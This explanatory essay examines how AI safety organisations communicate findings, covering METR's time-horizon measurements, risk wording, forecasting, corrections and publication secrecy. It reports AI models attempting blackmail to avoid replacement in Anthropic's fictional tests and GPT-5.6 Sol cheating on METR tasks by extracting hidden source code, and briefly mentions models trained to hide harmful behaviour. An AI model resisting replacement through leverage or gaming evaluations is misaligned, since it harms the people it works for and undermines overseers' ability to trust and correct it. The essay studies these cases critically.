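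A two-hour time horizon describes how difficult a task is, and another common mistake is to think it means a model can work alone for two hours. METR explains this on its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and adds that AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The people METR timed were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do anyone's day job. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on a small set of real changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At that ratio, a maintainer would take about 7 to 24 minutes to do two hours of a newcomer's work.

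Readers also treat the figures as more precise than they are. One of the paper's main authors set out its limits in a January 2026 note for METR (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

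He still stands by the long-run trend, and there is a good argument for this. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the trend would reach any given level about 3.3 doublings later, since 2^3.3 is roughly 10. At seven months per doubling, the delay would be about two years, which is small compared with the errors people usually make when forecasting technology.

The argument doesn't answer every criticism. Marcus considers the vertical axis arbitrary, because a different but equally reasonable set of tasks could give the same model a very different horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR took its human times from a small, biased sample of its peers. Errors in those times would distort the trend if they grow with task length, but not if they are constant. METR's note concedes that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could be misjudging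 how much progress sped up in 2025.

METR now warns on its page of current results that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The notice appears with the graph, where even a hurried reader might see it.

### Telling readers how far to trust a claim

Apollo Research published five norms for science communication in November 2025. Apollo commits to communicating truthfully and directly, basing its policy proposals on its research, inviting peer review and a range of outside views, and working closely with government bodies. It also promises, all else being equal, to act in ways that prevent the field from eroding, for instance through a "race to the bottom" in the quality of evaluations. These broad norms would rule out a false title for METR's graph, but they wouldn't have helped METR much in choosing between two true ones.

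Open Philanthropy's older guidance, Luke Muehlhauser's *Reasoning Transparency* (December 2017), is more practical. Muehlhauser starts from the idea that readers want to know how much to change their minds. He recommends opening with a summary, showing which evidence matters most, and stating how confident you are in each major claim and what supports it. He admits that his own report on carbohydrates and obesity didn't make clear that randomised trials had influenced his conclusions most.

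Under this guidance, a claim can have weak support as long as the author says so. The support might be a careful reading of several studies, a quick skim of one, an expert's opinion or a hunch. In a report on insomnia, Muehlhauser introduced one claim about a sleep-tracking method with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", because he had taken it from reviews without looking at the original studies. He also warned that his cost estimates for future research came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by a factor of ten. Scientific papers rarely include such remarks, although these take seconds to write and help readers see which claims to check before relying on them.

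Muehlhauser also told readers of his report on consciousness that he had held its four key assumptions before he began, and that he was more convinced of them by the end. He said this might be because the arguments were good or because of confirmation bias. Disclosing this kind of expectation partly answers METR's worry about its own worldview, because readers can then allow for it. Researchers can do this in a blog post, which has more room than a graph title.

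Full transparency takes a lot of work. The charity evaluator GiveWell attached 125 endnotes to one review, and Muehlhauser doesn't think most analysts should go that far. A few extra sentences are often enough. METR's prediction about "month-long projects", for example, could have read:

> If the trend since 2019 continues, then sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031 AI models will succeed about half the time on self-contained software tasks that take a person a month. We are fairly confident in the past trend but less sure that it will continue. Our evidence comes from 170 tasks that a program could score, none longer than 30 hours. We have not tested month-long projects or work that involves other people.

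The dates come from the paper, which defines a month as 167 working hours. The longer version makes clear that METR was extrapolating to tasks more than five times as long as any it had tested. If METR only had room for a title, it could write "AI's time horizon on automatically scored software tasks doubles about every seven months", which still includes the most important limit.

### Numbers or words for catastrophic risk

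Muehlhauser advises stating confidence but doesn't specify whether to use words or numbers. The choice matters most when the claim is about a catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models might act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and called it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic later described the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

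Supporters of numbers can point out that readers may interpret "very low" differently, with one thinking of 1 in 100 and another of 1 in 100,000. Readers also can't tell from "higher than for earlier models" whether the risk rose by a tenth or tenfold. The ambiguity gets worse when an argument has several steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, and a report calls the chance of each, given the ones before it, "low". The combined risk is 1 in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if "low" means 10%, but 1 in a million if it means 1%.

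Giving estimates as numbers also reveals disagreements. When the journalist in The Star asked METR's researchers how likely it was that an "intelligence explosion" (AI systems building ever better AI systems) would begin in 2026, their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%. They could all have answered "unlikely", which would have hidden that some of them thought it at least ten times as likely as others did.

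On the other hand, nobody has data on how often AI causes a catastrophe, so a figure like 0.3% would suggest a precision that no one has. Newspapers would probably quote it without the caveats. It would also be almost impossible to check, because if someone estimates a 1% risk for a year and the year passes safely, we still hardly know whether 0.01% or 5% would have been a better estimate. A company might also feel pressure to choose a figure just below the level that would delay a product, though it can do the same with words.

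In a statement that Muehlhauser uses as an example, Open Philanthropy found a reasonable compromise by putting the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". Readers learn both the estimated size of the risk and how firmly Open Philanthropy holds each figure. Muehlhauser did something similar when he published probabilities that various animals are conscious and warned that the numbers were hard to justify and might be unstable.

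Risk reports would be more useful if they gave ranges like these, especially for each step of an argument, so that a reader who disagrees with one step can redo the calculation. But giving a number doesn't make a weak argument stronger. METR objected that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its rating of the risk from automated research as "very low", and the same objection would have applied equally to "below 1%".

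### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes an experiment in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. The model was given emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only accept its replacement or attempt blackmail, and the model often threatened to expose the affair. In *Agentic Misalignment*, published the next month, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a similar scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs.

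The first experiment made news around the world. The BBC, for instance, reported in its headline that an AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed. That accurately describes what happened in the test, but someone who read only the headline wouldn't know that the company was fictional or that the model had so few options.

Critics of such demonstrations have a strong point about the 96%, which is the rate of blackmail within a scenario that Anthropic built to provoke bad behaviour. Estimating how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use requires multiplying that rate by the chance that a model ends up in such a situation, which Anthropic's experiment did not measure. A company's email archive rarely contains both a plan to replace the assistant and compelling material for blackmail. Anthropic acknowledged that putting these facts side by side might have prompted the model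 to use them. The researchers who compared work on scheming with the ape-language experiments had similar worries about vivid anecdotes.

Defenders can reply that a safety test should be contrived. Car makers crash cars into walls on purpose, and nobody accuses them of misleading drivers. Anthropic's experiments showed, before anyone had been hurt, that models from several companies would do something seriously harmful despite their safety training. Anthropic also varied the scenario to see what drove the behaviour, released its code, and said it knew of no such case in real use at the time. Most people find "misalignment" hard to picture but understand blackmail immediately, so a demonstration like this can inform politicians who would never read a technical report.

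*Agentic Misalignment* reports that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. A sceptic could take this as evidence that the behaviour depends heavily on how the model interprets an artificial scene. The result is also worrying, because the model behaved worse when it appeared to believe that someone could get hurt.

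The experiments are good evidence that these models could attempt blackmail, but poor evidence of how often they would. Crash tests differ in this respect, because car makers know roughly how often cars crash and at what speeds. A slightly longer headline could make the distinction clear, for example "AI tried blackmail in a fictional test that left it few other options". Journalists write their own headlines, but researchers choose which figure goes at the top of the summary and can state the test conditions in the same sentence.

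### Accuracy and advocacy

METR has a rule relevant to such demonstrations, although its notes don't mention Anthropic's. It says it designs research to convince itself and an informed, sceptical audience. It tries not to create evaluations that it considers uninformative but expects to provoke strong emotions, or to seek clicks in ways that leave people with a worse understanding. It accepts that "advocacy-shaped" communication can have a place, but generally puts accuracy ahead of influence.

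An advocate would reply that accuracy does little good if nobody listens. Suppose a serious danger is two years away and a law takes 18 months to pass. A balanced report that reaches 500 specialists may then do less good than a simple message that reaches the whole legislature. AI companies also advertise their products without listing every caveat, so if safety researchers always speak cautiously, the public may hear mostly from one side. An advocate can also be persuasive without lying, since it is normal in politics to choose the most striking of several true findings and say plainly what the government should do about it.

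The weakness of this argument is that it depends on the advocate being right about the danger. METR rejected the "right takeaway" approach to its graph because its staff might be wrong about AI, and that worry is greater for a campaign, which spreads its organisers' mistakes to far more people. Caution also earns trust from readers with opposing views. Optimists cite METR's time horizons and sceptics cite its trial of programmers, and neither group would have much reason to trust an organisation that only published findings for one side.

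Accurate reporting may not always bring influence in the end. The time-horizon graph is one of the best-known charts in AI partly because people thought it covered far more than software.

Apollo's norms allow some advocacy, since it is expected to deal closely with governments and to make policy proposals, provided that these follow from its research. An organisation that advocates can earn more trust by publishing its measurements separately from its recommendations, so that readers who reject the policy can still use the data. It also helps if some organisations stick to measurement. If a campaigner exaggerates one of METR's findings, METR can say so publicly and expect to be believed, which would be much harder if it had been campaigning too.

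## Inviting disagreement and correcting errors

If METR expects people to believe it when it corrects someone else's exaggeration, it also has to correct its own mistakes. Nearly every organisation in the field claims to be open-minded. Outsiders can judge that claim by checking whether an organisation shows its drafts to people who disagree with it, pays staff to attack its conclusions, writes down its forecasts, and corrects published work that turns out to be wrong.

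### Asking the people most likely to object

The easiest of these procedures is to send a draft to someone who expects it to be wrong. A sceptic looks for the step where an argument fails, which friendly readers may miss because they tend to check whether the argument is clear.

In 2025, *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticised METR's work on time horizons, the task lengths at which AI models succeed half the time. The contributor, who wrote one of the tasks METR used, reran the analysis using only tasks that had never appeared online, so that AI models couldn't have seen them in training. In this analysis, models reached month-long time horizons in mid-2039, roughly a decade later than in METR's own extrapolation.

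METR's researchers replied in the comments. One said that METR would need to rethink its tasks and analysis if the result were right, but suspected that the contributor had accidentally removed the easiest tasks. Without those tasks, the older models failed everything and dropped out of the trend, which left about two years of data instead of six. Another researcher calculated that using 32 tasks instead of 170 makes the error bars about √(170/32) ≈ 2.3 times as wide, and that fitting a trend to a third of the time span makes them another three times as wide, or 6.9 times in total.

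The contributor had also counted a month as 730 hours of clock time, but METR meant 167 hours of work. Fixing these problems moved the date to mid-2030, only about half a year later than with all the tasks. METR's staff, who had the strongest motive to find the mistake, were the ones who found it. The contributor corrected the post and admitted that they should probably have shown METR the numbers before publishing.

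An organisation that asks sceptics to comment on its research should publish their comments, with their permission. If the comments stay private, the organisation can ignore them and still thank the sceptics in the acknowledgements, which makes the work look better tested than it was.

### Paying a team to attack the company's conclusions

Anthropic employs people to look for faults in its safety work. Evan Hubinger set up its Alignment Stress-Testing team in early 2024 to red-team the company's alignment techniques and evaluations, deliberately attacking them to show how they could fail. He and his colleagues had just trained models to hide harmful behaviour and found that standard safety training didn't remove it. Hubinger (2024) explained in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* that the company had since added a mandate for internal review to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of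 voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk.

An internal team can read unpublished results and question the people who produced them, which few outside critics can do. But its members work for the company they criticise, and most of them presumably joined because they thought its general approach was right. They may be very good at finding flaws in an experiment but less inclined to ask whether the company should be building the model at all. Hubinger has asked readers of an online forum what Anthropic should do differently, noting that he had already heard the suggestion that it shut down. He promised to read every answer but said he probably wouldn't reply, to avoid revealing anything private.

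In 2025, Anthropic published its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, together with the team's review of the report and another by METR. The people who wrote the report largely agreed with both reviews and listed possible improvements in an appendix, but they did not endorse every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but decided to publish without waiting.

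This was better than negotiating until everyone agreed, because a consensus report wouldn't have shown readers which steps Anthropic's own specialists doubted. However, one published review doesn't show how much influence the team usually has. Anthropic could make this clearer by reporting each year how many reviews the team completed and how many changed a decision.

### Writing forecasts down

Dated forecasts guard against hindsight bias, as the experts' predictions did in METR's trial of AI coding tools. On 14 January 2026, a forecaster who now works at METR recorded predictions about AI progress that year. The following month, with ten months of the year left, the forecaster wrote in the Planned Obsolescence blog post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the predictions about software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

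A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

B = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a researcher makes three forecasts about a new model:

| Event | Forecast (f) | Outcome (o) | (f − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
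| The model beats the current record on a coding test | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| The model cheats on the test | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| The developer delays the release | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The researcher's Brier score is (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.18. A perfect forecaster would score 0, one who was certain and wrong every time would score 1, and someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25. Nearly all of this researcher's penalty comes from the forecast about cheating.

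Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If someone believes an event has probability p but reports f, their expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest when f equals p. Someone who believes 70% and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.21. If they exaggerate to 90%, they can expect a worse score of 0.25.

Forecasters who pick easy questions will score well, so comparisons are only fair when people answer the same ones. If one model in five cheats, a forecaster who always says 20% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16, but can't tell anyone which models to worry about. Three forecasts are also far too few to separate skill from luck.

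### The grading of AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting non-profit, published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. In February 2026 the project graded its predictions for 2025. It found that the trends it could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, a development predicted for two years after publication would take about three years.

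The project couldn't calculate a Brier score because the scenario describes a single sequence of events without giving a probability for each. The project also graded its own predictions, and the 65% figure depends on which measures it included and how it weighted them. But its predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong, and it told readers that measurable progress had been slower than expected.

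The model behind the project's timelines had already faced a tougher examination from outside. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of it. In one version of the model, each doubling of AI's time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, then infinitely many doublings take

5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

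The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in just over four years, however short it was at the start. Titotal argued that the authors had done little to justify this curve and that it fitted past data badly. Titotal also found that a graph the authors had shared didn't match the curve in their model.

Eli Lifland, a co-author, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the published forecast. He still defended the idea of accelerating growth, arguing that an AI that can do a one-year project may need to learn little more to do a two-year project, so later doublings could well be easier than earlier ones. In December 2025 the project published a new model, which put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had.

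METR's measurements can't yet show whether growth in AI time horizons is accelerating. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, found that four growth curves fitted the existing results about equally well but gave widely different forecasts. Steady exponential growth gave a 95% range of June 2031 to October 2033 for reaching a time horizon of 125 years, while one accelerating curve gave July 2028 to March 2032. A forecaster who chooses between these curves is relying mostly on prior beliefs, and should tell readers so.

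The reanalysis needed correcting too. Its author had written that METR's horizons for 80% success applied only to tasks of typical difficulty for their length, and so were much too long for a task picked at random. People who work with METR replied that its method was already closer to the random-task version, and the author withdrew the description. The reanalysis's estimates of the 80% horizon were still very different from METR's. One of the people who replied, a statistician who had built a separate model, corrected their own comparison with METR's results after another reader questioned it. Nobody seemed embarrassed, which probably made it easier for the next person to admit a mistake.

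### How METR corrected its time horizons

On 3 March 2026, METR fixed an error in the statistical model behind its time horizons. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

For each AI model, METR meant to choose the success curve that made the observed results most likely. But its software also subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of β, the curve's steepness, and so favoured flatter curves. Statisticians often use this technique, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise, but METR had no good reason to push the steepness towards zero.

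For a strong AI model, METR has many results on tasks the model can do and few on tasks it can't. The penalty used in fitting the curve flattened it, so predicted success fell more slowly beyond the tasks the model usually completes. The curve then reached 50% at a longer task length, which made the 50% horizon too long. For weak models the penalty tended to shorten the 50% horizon, and it lowered the 80% horizon for models in general. METR removed the effect by raising the weight on the data from 10 to 100,000, which made the penalty negligible.

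METR recorded the correction in one line of the update log on its results page. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also listed it among the organisation's recent work, with a link to a post on X. On 20 March, Alexander Barry explained the correction in detail in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). He set out the old formula, the new one and the effect on different models, but didn't explain how METR had found the error. A paragraph on that would have been useful, because other teams fit similar curves and could run the same check.

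Barry acknowledged that after one clear mistake, it was natural to wonder whether there were others, and he tested other choices in the analysis. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest time horizon, at about 12 hours.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls to about 9 hours |
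| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjust for errors in the human task times | Falls by roughly 25% to 40%, with great uncertainty |

Oddly, giving Opus 4.6 extra successes shortens its horizon. Its occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and without them the curve drops more steeply and reaches 50% sooner. The horizon also falls when the public tasks are removed. Barry thought this was more likely because a handful of tasks can move the result a long way than because the model had seen the answers in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry's simple checks of the main tasks responsible found no sign of memorisation.

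Most of Barry's changes kept the estimates within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. The changes also mostly shortened recent horizons, which are METR's best-known numbers. METR deserves credit for publishing these checks.

Outsiders have also used METR's data to find weaknesses in its work. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models' time horizons stayed between one and four hours in 2025, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The post praises METR for publishing the information that revealed this. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228.

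### Whose times METR counts

The contributor who misjudged the date of month-long horizons had a better criticism of METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. METR let the people it timed give up, generally stopped them after eight hours, and averaged only the successful attempts.

Suppose four people would need 2, 4, 12 and 20 hours to finish a task, but only the first two finish within the time limit. The geometric mean, the kind of average METR uses, is √(2 × 4) ≈ 2.8 hours for those two and about 6.6 hours for all four. By using the lower figure, METR would treat a hard task as a fairly short one and give too little credit to an AI model that completed it.

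When nobody finished a task, METR estimated its length, and the contributor trusted these estimates even less. For the contributor's own task, METR's main evidence was the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor was confident that neither of them had lied, but disliked the incentive to do so. METR's data also listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

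Removing every task whose length was estimated hardly changed the trend. The contributor suggested that METR might have adjusted well for bias in its estimates, or that AI models failed most of those tasks, so their exact length didn't matter. If the second explanation is right, errors in the estimates will matter more as models improve and complete more of these tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people were timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

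A METR researcher told the contributor that METR had already spent over $150,000 on timing people and wished it had human times for every task. In 2026 METR was still averaging only successful attempts. Barry said that allowing for failed attempts would be reasonable but that he couldn't manage it in his analysis. METR has therefore accepted the criticism but not yet solved the problem. Expense is a fair excuse for only part of this, because counting the people who gave up requires a better statistical model, which costs much less than hiring more programmers.

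### Three time horizons for one model

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same standard set-up (METR, 2026). In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
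|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each treatment can be defended. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task properly, though it might be able to. Discarding these attempts avoids guessing whether it could, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

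METR published all three values and said it did not consider any of them a robust measurement. It could have released nothing, since its usual policy is to release a time horizon once it has an estimate it is confident in. It could also have reported only 11.3 hours and cited its standard method, and few readers would have known that another choice gave a figure more than 20 times as large.

In a post that OpenAI had to approve, METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The inference is reasonable, but METR's own test could not have confirmed it.

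### Redwood's correction of 2022

In 2022, Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, acknowledged that the tone of one of its reports had been too positive. Such a mistake is harder to admit than a statistical error, because no calculation can show how positive a report should be.

For its first large project, Redwood tried to build an AI system that would almost never make one particular kind of mistake. A language model continued short stories, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation in which someone got hurt. Redwood used adversarial training, in which people searched for examples that fooled the classifier and the team then trained it on them. The researchers hoped similar methods might one day prevent rare but catastrophic failures in more powerful systems.

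In May 2022 Redwood reported that adversarial training had made the classifier harder to fool. Contractors using a search tool needed 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. These results were accurate, but Redwood had hoped for a system with no failures that anyone could find.

That September the team published a much less favourable assessment. The team could still find failures by sampling stories at random, and adversarial training had not made them less frequent. The classifier also missed some very obvious injuries. The team did not claim to have shown that the method doesn't work, since poor choices during training might explain the results. In a note added to the original announcement, Redwood said the tone had been too positive given the weak results.

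Within a few months, Redwood placed the correction where readers of the original claim would see it. It did not overcorrect by declaring the whole method a failure. Few organisations in the field have been as direct about the gap between what they found and how they described it, though the episode is now mainly of historical interest because Redwood has moved on to other research.

### Why small groups defer

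All of these procedures depend on someone being willing to object. In a small field with a strong sense of mission, people have several reasons to keep quiet even if nobody threatens them.

Many organisations depend on the same few funders, so a researcher who criticises a rival's project may later need money from the people who funded it. Colleagues are often friends or housemates, and a harsh review can damage the reviewer's social life. Shared beliefs may discourage criticism the most. Someone who thinks that AI could soon cause a catastrophe, and that their organisation is one of the few trying to prevent it, will easily see criticism as a distraction from urgent work. People who doubt the danger rarely apply to work at these organisations.

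Deferring is often sensible for an individual, because a new researcher who disagrees with a colleague of ten years' experience is probably the one who is wrong. But when everyone defers, the group loses information. Suppose 11 researchers each have a 65% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they judge independently and vote, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. If ten of them copy the most senior person, the group will be right only 65% of the time, though an outsider would probably trust its unanimous answer more than a split vote.

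A team can reduce this problem by having people write down their estimates before a discussion, then speak in order from most junior to most senior. These steps don't address beliefs that everyone already held, so comments from people outside the group are very important.

### Accounts of MIRI and CFAR

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was one of the first organisations to work on AI risk. It had close ties to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking, and their social circles largely overlapped. In October 2021 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published an account of her time in and around the two organisations. Her account followed one by a former member of Leverage Research, another group in the San Francisco Bay Area, about her experiences there.

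Taylor wrote that MIRI told its researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because the question might force someone to reveal that they had a secret project. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. MIRI later adopted a formal policy of keeping most of its research private. Taylor also wrote that she was discouraged from publishing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, because discussing this openly could make it arrive sooner. She found the restriction hard to challenge because doing so would have meant discussing the subject she had been asked to avoid.

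People from both organisations joined a long public argument about her post. Some commenters recognised the pressures she described, while others thought her account was unrepresentative or defended the secrecy as a reasonable response to a serious danger. Taylor had also written about mental-health crises in the community, including her own. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that she had left out the influence of a social group outside MIRI and CFAR.

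Taylor's account is fairly good evidence of what she was told and how it affected her, because she was there and put her name to it. It is weak evidence of how most staff felt or what caused anyone's illness, and the events it describes are now about a decade old. MIRI's rule against asking about colleagues' projects is the detail most relevant to research quality because, whatever the reasons for the rule, researchers can't point out mistakes in work they don't know about.

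### Anonymous critiques of Redwood and Conjecture

In 2023 an anonymous group called Omega published critiques of two AI safety organisations on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the first, Omega argued that Redwood had produced too little research for the roughly $20 million it had received, had too few experienced machine learning researchers and engaged too little with the wider field. The group also criticised how Redwood treated staff and described close personal ties between Redwood's leaders and its main funder, Open Philanthropy. Redwood's leaders responded publicly, accepting some of the criticism of their research and disputing other parts.

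The other critique covered Conjecture, a London company that combined safety research with commercial products. Omega judged Conjecture's research weak, thought the company had expanded too quickly, and questioned whether its leaders described their plans consistently to different audiences. Conjecture saw a draft and disputed much of it.

Anonymity is understandable when a critic's next employer or funder may be a friend of the people criticised, but it prevents readers from finding out whether the critic is a rival or a former employee with a grievance. Anyone can check Omega's claims about funding and published papers, and Redwood had already conceded that it had oversold its first major project. Readers can use this information to judge for themselves whether the output was poor value. Outsiders can't question the sources for the claims about working conditions and the leaders' candour,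 so those claims are weak evidence on their own. They give a funder or board good reason to interview former staff in confidence, but they don't justify a firm conclusion about either organisation.

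## Deciding what gets published

AI safety organisations keep some of their research private, often for good reasons. But people can't correct research they haven't seen, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether an organisation held back a finding because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

### Reasons to withhold research

The most obvious reason to hold back research is that people could misuse it. A paper on getting round a model's safeguards helps the developer fix them, but it also helps attackers until the fix is ready.

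Safety research can also speed up AI development. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) illustrates this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic gives upper and lower bounds for each result, which makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so a safety idea of that kind would be fine to share. Probability theory alone can't recognise a picture of a cat, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. MIRI thought its own ideas might turn out like either example, and that it would be very hard to know which in advance.

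Other reasons for withholding findings concern companies' interests. Outside evaluators often promise to keep the secrets of developers that give them access. A developer may also fear that a finding will put off customers, help a competitor or draw a regulator's attention.

If a company's researchers discover a phrase that gets its chatbot to explain how to make a poison, publishing the phrase would help poisoners. It might also reveal how the company's filter works, break a confidentiality agreement with the firm that supplied the filter, and embarrass the company just before a launch. Because all of these reasons apply at once, even the managers who decide against publishing may not be sure which one persuaded them. Outsiders see no paper, as they would if the team had never run the test.

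In a case like this, the company could usually publish how often the safeguard failed and leave out the phrase. The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold the details of an attack, but it rarely justifies hiding that the attack worked.

### How Apollo and METR restrict information

Apollo Research practises differential publishing, which means sharing each piece of research with a wider or narrower audience depending on its expected benefit and harm. Every new project starts at the most restricted level, and anyone who wants to share it more widely has to justify doing so. Apollo also runs an experiment only if it judges beforehand that the benefits clearly outweigh the harms, so it never produces some of the riskiest findings.

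The argument for starting closed is that Apollo can publish later but can't take a paper back. The drawback is that opening a closed project takes work, and staff who have moved on to the next one may not bother. An unflattering result about a client is especially likely to stay closed, because the client has no reason to ask for its release. Apollo's published norms don't specify who decides whether to open a project or when anyone reviews a closed one. If Apollo reviewed each closed project after, say, six months, someone would have to decide to keep it closed.

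METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. The levels cover access to unreleased models, relationships with developers, policy work and funding. Staff include the level in the names of documents and Slack channels. When a company gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR assigns the model an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers on that evaluation can see the model's outputs, and they use the codename even with people who know which company the model came from. METR shares its own methods and tasks more freely among its staff and eventually publishes much of this work.

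METR needs rules like these, because developers would otherwise share much less with it. But the rules also mean that its staff may comment publicly on a developer only on the basis of public information. A researcher can point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Outside official communication, though, they should avoid saying that no company has a model close to doing a certain task, because if they have tested unreleased models, this would reveal what those models can't do. People therefore can't infer much from a METR researcher not commenting on a company.

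METR trains new staff with mock questioning, and logs slips and near misses to learn from them. These measures guard against revealing too much. METR could also log findings that stayed private for longer than necessary.

### MIRI's closed research

MIRI went further in 2018 and made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

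MIRI withheld research only partly because publishing it might be dangerous. It was also in a hurry, and thought that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders would take time and do little good. Its researchers had been avoiding some lines of thought in case these helped someone build more powerful AI, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they knew that nothing would get out. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only if they wanted to release it. This reasoning is sensible, but because MIRI had several reasons for withholding work, even people who knew the policy well couldn't tell whether it had withheld a particular result because it was dangerous or because it was unfinished.

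MIRI expected substantial drawbacks. It would have more trouble recruiting researchers and getting useful criticism from other scientists, and donors would have less evidence that its work deserved support.

Two years later, in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI announced that the research its leaders had been most excited about had "largely failed". Nate Soares, then its executive director, was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Outside specialists might have helped answer that question if they had seen the work. MIRI deserves credit for admitting the failure plainly, but its short description of the project gave other researchers little to learn from. MIRI's main donors kept funding it despite the policy. It had received about $6.4 million that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy.

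The failure shows how much an organisation can spend on work that almost nobody outside it can check. It doesn't prove that secrecy was a mistake, since the research might have failed even if it had been done openly.

MIRI has since moved policy and communications ahead of research. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that MIRI had lost hope that technical work would succeed in time and had found the public more receptive than expected. He called candid communication a good default and planned to expand the research team so that it could communicate its results better. The post includes a note from a colleague who disagreed with the new strategy and wanted to keep a substantial focus on research.

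By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) had scaled back its ambitions for alignment research and was preparing governance papers and a book. For 2026, MIRI (2025) planned to produce less new material and help others use what it already had. MIRI now publishes policy memos, including one on China's willingness to cooperate on AI, and runs a news channel called AI StopWatch. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence and has to argue for this in public, so a policy of default secrecy would no longer suit most of its work.

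### What readers can infer from silence

Withholding research affects people who never learn it exists. If nobody has reported that a product is harmful, most people will assume it is probably safe. That assumption is more reasonable if the people who study the product usually publish bad news.

Let p be the chance that a product is harmful before anyone studies it, d the chance that a study detects the harm if it exists, and q the chance that the organisation publishes a bad finding. A harmful product escapes a public warning if the study misses the harm, which has probability 1 − d, or finds it and the organisation says nothing, which has probability d(1 − q). These add up to 1 − dq. If studies never raise false alarms, a harmless product always escapes a warning. By Bayes' rule, then,

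P(harm given silence) = p(1 − dq) / [p(1 − dq) + (1 − p)].

Suppose 300 of 1,000 products are harmful, and studies detect 80% of the harmful ones. The studies will find 240 and miss 60. If organisations publish every bad finding, 760 products get no warning, and 60 of those, or about 8%, are harmful. If they publish only a quarter of their bad findings, they warn the public about 60 products and keep quiet about 180. Then 940 products get no warning, and 240 of those, or about 26%, are harmful.

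| Bad findings published (q) | Chance of harm given silence |
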